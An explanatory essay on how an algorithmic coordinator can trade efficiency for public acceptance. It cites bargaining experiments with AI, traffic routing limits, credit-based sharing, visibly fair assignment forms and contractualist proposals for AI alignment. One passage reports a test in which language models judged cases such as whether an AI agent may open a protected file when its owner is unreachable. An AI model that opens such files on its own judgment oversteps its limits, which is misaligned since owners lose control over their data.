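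Repetition may explain part of the disagreement, since a player who expects more offers can refuse a bad one in the hope of a better one later. People also use refusals to teach. In another ultimatum-game experiment, participants who learned that their choices would train an AI became less willing to accept unfair offers, even though refusing cost them money. A coordinator might therefore see more refusals if its system learns from people's behaviour.

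It also matters who receives the algorithm's share. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain over 100 points in real time, either with each other or with an agent based on GPT, OpenAI's language model. Players took turns making offers for up to three stages, and points were worth less in later stages. For the player who received the first offer, a second-stage point was worth only 0.4 of a first-stage point, so refusing 30 points and then getting 60 would leave that player with 24.

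People were about as willing to accept unfair offers from the AI as from a person, but they accepted the AI's unfair offers more readily when its earnings could go to another participant. This suggests that people may be more tolerant of an algorithm's unfair offer if they can see that someone else benefits. In most real allocations someone else does benefit, because a landing slot or school place that one person loses usually goes to another.

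People may respond to an algorithm in ways other than refusing. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for their partner, who still received the money. Expected payoffs were 6 percent lower overall when participants knew they were dealing with ChatGPT, and 10 percent lower in the ultimatum game. Participants offered less and were less likely to expect kindness in return.

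A combined measure of the lowest offer participants would accept and how well they repaid trust was almost the same with a person (0.63) as with ChatGPT (0.62). But Niszczota and Antoniou cite later work by Dvorak and colleagues as showing that people demand higher offers from a language model, so the evidence on refusal is mixed. Fu and colleagues also found that people offered less to an AI than to a person. A coordinator that counted only refusals would miss this loss of goodwill, just as it could miss shading.

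When participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did when they knew it was a person. So the loss came from knowing about the AI, not from what it decided. A school district could hardly use this finding, because it would have to hide how it drew up its timetable.

The sums in these games are small, and larger ones can change people's behaviour. In an ultimatum-game experiment in India, 916 people divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. People were less likely to reject a low offer when the sum was larger. Someone who refuses 10 cents to show displeasure loses little, so the Dublin figures may overstate how many people would turn down something valuable.

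But the ultimatum game may also understate resistance to real schemes, because a player who rejects an offer gets nothing, whereas Boston's parents got their old school hours back. If protest has a good chance of restoring the baseline, d can be close to r, and even a small loss may be worth fighting.

### Dislike in surveys and behaviour at work

Fu and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues in which many responders preferred a human bargaining partner even when this cost them money. The responders therefore acted on their dislike of algorithms rather than just stating it, but they were choosing an opponent, not deciding whether to accept a particular allocation.

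People who only imagine working under an algorithm may exaggerate how much they would dislike it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* notes that participants in case studies often view algorithmic managers more positively than people who read invented scenarios. One possible reason is that workers who hated the system had already left, so the institute's researchers propose field experiments on online labour markets. They have run a first one with 504 participants.

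In a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, workers received their lists of items to collect from either a computer terminal or a human manager. Those who used the terminal considered the lists fairer and worked almost 20 percent more efficiently. Amazon's managers, by contrast, overrode their staffing software, which threatened their control over staff. Alibaba's pickers lost nothing by getting their lists from a computer, since they had to follow somebody's list either way.

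## How a coordinator can trade efficiency against acceptance

People seem to mind what they lose under a scheme more than they mind that an algorithm proposed it. A coordinator can therefore often win acceptance by changing the scheme, though this usually makes it less efficient. Road traffic is a good case for working out how much efficiency is lost, because drivers can easily ignore a route they dislike.

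### The price of fairness on two roads

Suppose everyone in a town drives to the same place each morning by one of two roads. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes when everyone uses it, 30 when half do, and so on in proportion.

If drivers choose for themselves, they all end up on B, because B is never slower than A and becomes faster as soon as anyone leaves it. Every trip then takes 60 minutes. If a share x of drivers used B and the rest used A, the average trip in hours would be

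(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

The average travel time is lowest when x is one half, at 45 minutes. The drivers on A take 60 minutes, as before, and those on B take 30. Nobody is worse off than at the baseline, so the best split is individually rational. But any driver on A could save 30 minutes by switching to B. In the first section's condition for complying, d is greater than v, so these drivers would defect even if they didn't feel owed anything. If they all switched, the gain would disappear.

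A coordinator could reduce the temptation by promising that no trip will take more than 1.25 times as long as the quickest one. B must then take at least 48 minutes, so 80 percent of drivers use it.

| Arrangement | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers choose | 0% | – | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Limit of 1.25 | 20% | 60 | 48 | 50.4 | 64% |
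| Limit of 1.5 | 33% | 60 | 40 | 46.7 | 89% |
| Best split | 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 | 100% |

The price of fairness is the share of the possible benefit that a rule gives up, so it depends on what the coordinator counts as the benefit. If the benefit is time saved, the 1.25 limit gives up 36 percent of it. If the coordinator counts all the time people spend driving, the average trip is only 12 percent longer than at the best split. The gap is even wider for the ten-person scheme in the first section, where refusing to let anyone lose gave up 13 percent of the total but all of the 30 units the scheme would have added. A coordinator who reports a low price of fairness should therefore say what it is a percentage of.

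The loss also grows faster as the rule gets stricter. A limit of 1.5 loses 11 percent of the gain, and tightening it to 1.25 loses another 25 percentage points. The limit moves drivers from A to B, which slows everyone on B and leaves trips on A just as long. At a limit of 1.25, switching from A to B saves 12 minutes instead of 30.

Many people accept some loss of efficiency for a more equitable allocation, at least when public money is being spent. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues studied online advertisements for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the advertiser aimed for the most enrolments per dollar, few Spanish speakers enrolled, because reaching them cost more. In a survey of 1,532 Americans, respondents generally preferred enrolling fewer people overall if that meant enrolling more Spanish speakers. Most respondents presumably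 gave up nothing themselves, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would react to a loss of their own, such as a longer drive.

### Limiting detours in real cities

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2005), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, tested a similar limit on models of seven road networks, most of them in Berlin. Their program looks for the lowest total travel time but may only recommend routes that are not much longer than the shortest one, where a route's length is its travel time when drivers choose their own routes.

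In the district of Neukölln, total travel time was 2,903 units when drivers chose their own routes and 2,653 when the program could recommend any route to minimize the total. When it could recommend only routes within 2 percent of the shortest, the total was 2,732, which kept 68 percent of the gain. Unlike in the two-road example, the unrestricted recommendations left some drivers worse off. About 4.6 percent of drivers took at least 10 percent longer than when everyone chose freely, compared with 0.3 percent under the limit.

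The limit didn't make travel times equal for drivers making the same trip, because redirecting traffic changes how long each road takes. One driver in a hundred still took at least 30 percent longer than the fastest driver making the same trip, compared with at least 56 percent longer under the most efficient routing without the limit.

When Jahn and colleagues measured routes by their travel time on empty roads, any limit below 1.4 made total travel time in Neukölln higher than if the coordinator had done nothing. A fairness rule based on the wrong measure of travel time can therefore more than cancel the gain from coordination. Schulz (2006), in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, later showed mathematically that the method is both efficient and fair when it uses the travel times that result from drivers' own choices.

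These calculations assume that every driver follows the advice. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* describes a field trial with about 20,000 participants in which drivers followed half of the advice they received on the road, a rate the evaluators considered high. If the coordinator in the two-road example advises half the drivers to take A and only half of those do, the average trip takes 48.75 minutes. This keeps 75 percent of the gain from full compliance, because the first drivers to leave a crowded road help the most.

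A program can also learn how often people comply and plan accordingly. In a simulation from *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), such a program came within 2 percent of the travel time under perfect compliance. But it did only 0.2 percent better than a program that wrongly assumed everyone would comply.

It is less clear how much the length of a detour matters to drivers. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) review the evidence in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*. In surveys such as *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, people say they are less willing to comply as the detour gets longer. One survey found 80 percent compliance when the detour added 10 percent to the trip and a sharp drop beyond 30 percent. But in an American study of actual driving, 42 percent of drivers followed advice to switch routes when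 the difference in time was small and 39 percent when it was large. Drivers may refuse more out of habit or distrust of the advice than because of the lost minutes. If so, limiting detours would win over fewer drivers than the surveys suggest.

### Guarantees and payments

The simplest tool is individual rationality, the guarantee that no one loses. The share of the efficiency gain it gives up ranges from none, as on the two roads, to all of it, as in the ten-person scheme without payments. It can also increase efficiency, as ration-by-schedule did by giving airlines a reason to report delays. But it only ensures that people do no worse than before, so the drivers on A lose nothing but still see others get to work in half the time.

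Compensation deals with that comparison. Suppose drivers on B pay a toll that they consider as bad as 30 minutes of driving, and the coordinator divides the proceeds equally among all drivers. Drivers on both roads then end up as well off as if their trip took 45 minutes:

- On A, the trip takes 60 minutes, minus 15 minutes' worth of money received.
- On B, it takes 30 minutes, plus 30 for the toll, minus 15.

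Nobody gains by switching, and the coordinator keeps the full efficiency gain. However, the calculation assumes that everyone values time equally. If they don't, people have reason to misstate their price, as in the queue with private waiting costs. A toll also falls hardest on people with little money. Vosough and Roncoli note that road pricing has often failed because the public disliked it.

Paying drivers to take the slower road is more popular than charging them for the faster one. Vosough and Roncoli asked people in Helsinki and Amsterdam to imagine a 20-minute commute and choose how long a detour they would accept, up to 8 minutes. People accepted longer detours when offered a reward, whether the purpose was safety, lower emissions or quieter neighbourhoods. But if taxpayers fund the rewards, people who never use either road may object.

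### Taking turns and keeping credits

If the same people meet every day, they can share the burden without money. Drivers who alternate between A and B average 45 minutes. They still have a reason to cheat on their slow days, but they know others will take a turn tomorrow.

Szep, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Give and take*, asked commuters whether they would join a scheme that sent them on a slower route on two or four days out of ten, adding three or seven minutes each time. One group read that this would help other travellers, and the other read that participants would also save time overall. The request for a sacrifice appealed more to people whose moral outlook centres on care for others, while the shared benefit appealed more to people who care about fairness.

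Szep and colleagues argue that the scheme with a shared benefit is more likely to last. Declining to make a sacrifice is merely ungenerous, but it is unfair to drive on roads that others have cleared and never take a turn. This argument holds only if each participant gains in the long run, and people may not notice the gain when ordinary traffic varies by more than the time saved. The commuters also only said what they would do in a hypothetical scheme.

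Rotation works best when turns change often and are about equally burdensome. Boston never enforced its rule that schools should trade start times every five years. By the time a switch is due, people may have organised their lives around their current place.

Credits are a more flexible version of taking turns. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, consider groups that pool something they own, such as computers, and need different amounts at different times. In one of their examples, three groups own one computer each. Groups 1 and 2 need two computers every day. Group 3 needs none for two days and then six. A standard rule divides the computers each day as equally as it can among the groups that want them, and ignores the past:

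| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2, without credits | 1.5 each | 1.5 each | 1 each | 4 each |
| Group 3, without credits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups 1 and 2, with credits | 1.5 each | 1.5 each | 0 | 3 each |
| Group 3, with credits | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The standard rule is individually rational, because group 3 would have used just one computer on its own. But group 3 lent its computer for two days and got nothing back. Credit fairness roughly requires that lenders get priority when they want to recover what they lent, and that borrowers' guaranteed shares shrink by what they owe. Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, does this by giving a group one credit for each unit it lends and taking one away for each unit it borrows.

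They also proved that no rule that treats all participants alike can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. Their proof uses a group that needs 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 computers over five days. If the group reports its needs honestly, it must receive 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, a total of 4. If it pretends to need nothing on the first day, it receives 0, 1.5, 0, 0 and 3, a total of 4.5. The lie works because a rival borrows the extra computer on the first day and still owes one on the last day, so the rival has to give up its own.

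The group can gain from this lie only if it knows its needs several days ahead. Under LendRecoup, nobody can gain on the same day by misreporting that day's needs, so a coordinator might reasonably accept the remaining risk. Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 participants using demand data from a Google computing cluster. Nobody did worse under LendRecoup than they would have alone. Under two rival rules that try to even out what people receive over time, about 36 percent did worse than they would have alone, though even the worst-off lost only about 4 percent. All the rules put the same total amount of computing to use, so the guarantee did not reduce efficiency.

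If someone gives up an hour of computer time, an hour next week is worth about the same to them, but many other burdens are harder to make up for later. A family whose child starts school at 7:15 this year could receive a credit towards a better time, but the child might leave the school before the family could use it.

### Lotteries, gradual change and early consent

Drawing lots for the two roads gives everyone the same chance of getting the faster one. A lottery can make later trades easier, because a random starting order allows an efficient reordering that a fixed queue does not. But it ignores differences in need, and someone who drew A yesterday can still drive down B today. People dislike lotteries when they believe they already have a claim. The Copenhagen students, for example, disliked random service when they rated it as a way to run a queue.

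Phasing a scheme in by applying it to newcomers first avoids breaking most claims. Suppose the gain is proportional to the share of people covered, and the scheme covers another tenth of people each year. Over the first ten years, the coordinator gets 5.5 years' worth of the full gain, 45 percent less than if everyone were covered from the start. On the two roads, phasing in loses less of the gain, because moving just 10 percent of drivers to A brings 36 percent of it.

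Time to adjust can also help people already in the system. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (Bó, Caspari and Khanna, 2026) cites research on French teacher assignment in which allowing several years to meet staffing goals could reduce the short-term harm from displacement. But some schemes barely work when only partly implemented, as Boston's school officials concluded about start times. Phasing in a scheme also puts the burden on newcomers, who usually have no say, and makes those who would benefit wait longer.

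Asking people for consent before they know their own place in the allocation takes little effort and can achieve a lot. Before the draw for the two roads, every driver expects an average trip of 45 minutes under the best split and 50.4 minutes under the fairness rule's 1.25 limit. Self-interested drivers would therefore all vote against the fairness rule, though those assigned to road A may well regret it after the draw.

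Such consent is easy to get partly because people don't know what they are agreeing to. Boston's school board approved general goals before families saw their own schools' times, and its approval carried little weight afterwards. Before a vote, a coordinator could show people the worst result they might face, such as their child's school opening at 7:15. Fewer people would agree, but those who did would have less reason to feel misled.

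### Looking fair by asking less

A coordinator can also avoid complaints by not collecting the information that would justify them. Bó and colleagues study this in systems that rank people strictly, for example by exam results. A person has a legitimate grievance if someone ranked lower gets a post that the person prefers to their own. If everyone submits a full list of preferences, the only kind of rule that avoids such grievances without leaving desirable posts empty is one that lets people choose in order of rank.

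India used roughly this rule to assign senior civil servants to states, and many ended up near home, although the government wanted them to serve across the country. Since 2017, officers have ranked five zones and the states within each zone, instead of ranking all the states together.

A simplified example with two zones shows how this hides grievances. Asha has a better exam result than Ravi and would rather work in Punjab, in the north, than in Kerala, in the south. The form asks them to rank the states within each zone but not to compare the zones. The rule gives Asha Kerala, her favourite southern state, and gives Ravi Punjab. Bó and colleagues call such a rule visibly fair, because no violation of the order of merit appears in the preferences people could report.

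The same thing happened at the US Military Academy in 2006. Cadets ranked the branches of the army and said whether they would serve longer to improve their chances of getting into each one. But they couldn't say that they preferred their second choice with normal service to their first choice with longer service. A cadet could therefore lose out to someone ranked lower, and the Army couldn't see the problem because there was no record of it.

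Institutions have good reason to fear visible violations. Italy lets teachers rank whole districts or provinces when they apply for transfers, and its tie-breaking rule can place a lower-ranked teacher ahead of a higher-ranked one. This leads to more than 1,000 lawsuits a year, according to parliamentary testimony that Bó and colleagues cite.

Asking people for fewer comparisons also reduces efficiency. If Ravi would rather have Kerala, he and Asha could swap, and each zone would still have one officer. The coordinator can't suggest the swap because it never asked about this preference. In simulations, Bó and colleagues found that merging zones, which lets people report more comparisons, raised average welfare substantially. They also proved that for some sets of regional limits, no rule that collects preferences only once can be visibly fair, always respect the limits, and also find every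 improvement the limits allow.

Whether an honest coordinator may leave out the comparison depends mostly on what it has told people. If the government announces that it will spread officers across zones and use exam rank only within each zone, it has promised Asha no claim to Punjab, and leaving out the comparison saves her from answering a question that wouldn't affect the result. But if the government says that merit decides every post and designs the form so that nobody can prove otherwise, it is deceiving her. A reasonable test is whether the coordinator would be willing to publish its reason for leaving the question out.

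Concealment may not work for long. Asha knows which state she wanted, and if the results are public she can see who got it. The gap between v and r in the condition for complying is as large as before, and the form has only made her complaint harder to prove. If an AI system could infer her preference from other data, the coordinator could no longer plead ignorance.

### Whether the old arrangement deserves respect

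Each of these tools protects existing claims, buys them out or works around them. People disagree about whether a coordinator should respect a claim based only on habit.

The best argument for respecting settled expectations is that people plan their lives around them. A parent who took a job because school started at 8:30 is worse off if it starts at 7:15, even if the 8:30 start was set by chance. A coordinator that moved people whenever its program found a small improvement would also make planning ahead risky, and the program's total wouldn't include that harm.

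But this protects whoever happened to be ahead. If ten people have equal claims to 200 units, but one has 65 and the others have 15 each, giving everyone 20 would take 45 from the first person and so would violate individual rationality. Compensating that person in full would take back everything the other nine gained. Expectations can also form within an hour, as they did among the ultimatum-game players who grew used to generous offers.

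People who would override an unjust baseline argue that the first person was never entitled to 65 units. They think the coordinator should measure losses from the 20 units each person should have had, so nobody has to compensate the first person for losing the other 45. Boston officials made a similar argument about school start times that favoured richer neighbourhoods.

Somebody has to decide which baselines are unjust, and a coordinator that wants to push through an efficient scheme has an interest in finding that the old one was unfair. Even if the old scheme was unjust, the new one may be too. Boston's NAACP branch, for instance, opposed the new start times on behalf of some of the families that officials said they were helping.

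The coordinator can resolve part of this dispute by helping people adjust to the loss of an unfair advantage. A city could decide that a neighbourhood had no right to the best school hours and still pay for a year of after-school care while parents rearranged their work. That would respect the plans people had made without preserving the advantage. It wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the old hours were rightfully theirs.

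### What the people affected would agree to

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different approach for AI systems whose decisions affect people with conflicting interests. Contractualism is the view that the right rules are those people would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that people join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. This definition would rule out a form designed to mislead Asha.

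They suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by multiplying everyone's gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Here Δu is a person's gain compared with not cooperating. In the ten-person scheme, the tenth person's gain is −15, so they would refuse. If payments are possible, the product is highest when everyone gains equally. The nine winners would each pay 2 units, the tenth person would receive 18, and all ten would end up with 23. On the two roads, drivers who always take A gain nothing, so the product is zero for both the best split and the 1.25 limit. Taking turns would give everyone an average gain of 15 minutes.

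Working out what everyone would agree to takes time and information, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among less demanding approximations. A system might apply an existing rule in a familiar case, simulate a negotiation in an unusual one, and involve the people themselves when a simulation isn't enough. It should choose the method whose expected benefit most outweighs the time and information it requires.

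Levine and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving four language models 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to reason from rules did poorly on these cases and well on the easier half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose between the two methods first fell in between on both accuracy and length. Because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and the correct answers themselves, the experiment shows that models can apply the theory when told to, but not whether the people affected would accept the results.

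White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on that in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*. They showed American adults cartoons of children lining up for a snack and asked whether one child could go to the front, for instance to get a napkin after already receiving the snack. They predicted the answers from whether self-interested people who often met in such a line would agree to let each other through, and whether the child would get a snack without waiting for it. The predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with average judgements, though they had fitted the model to the same answers.

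The agreement part of their model, which builds on Allon and Hanany's, can be written as

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ cL/(cH − cL) × 1/(α(1 − α))

In this condition, cH is what a person in a hurry loses by waiting, cL is what anyone else loses, α is the share of people in a hurry, and δ is how much people care about the next time they meet, from 0 to 1. If hurried people lose five times as much as the others and make up half of the line, δ needs to be at least 0.5. If only one person in ten is in a hurry, δ needs to be about 0.74, because most people who give way will wait a long time for the favour to be returned. A coordinator should therefore find it easier to win acceptance for exceptions that everyone needs fairly often.

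This approach starts from what each person wants, which is a good answer to the charge that a coordinator imposes its own values. But it does not settle the dispute over unjust baselines. If people measure their gains from what they have now, the person with 65 units will refuse any agreement that leaves them with less. Levine and colleagues mention a version of contractualism in which an arrangement is instead acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. The nine people with 15 units could reasonably reject the old division, but the coordinator then has to judge what is reasonable, which brings back the disagreement the agreement was meant to avoid.

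Simulating people's agreement is also not the same as getting their consent. The simulation's accuracy depends on how well the system knows the people it represents, and schools with more disadvantaged students responded least to Boston's survey. People who never took part may see no reason to be bound by what a model predicted they would accept. Levine and colleagues consider real negotiation especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. A new timetable for a whole city's schools is such a situation.
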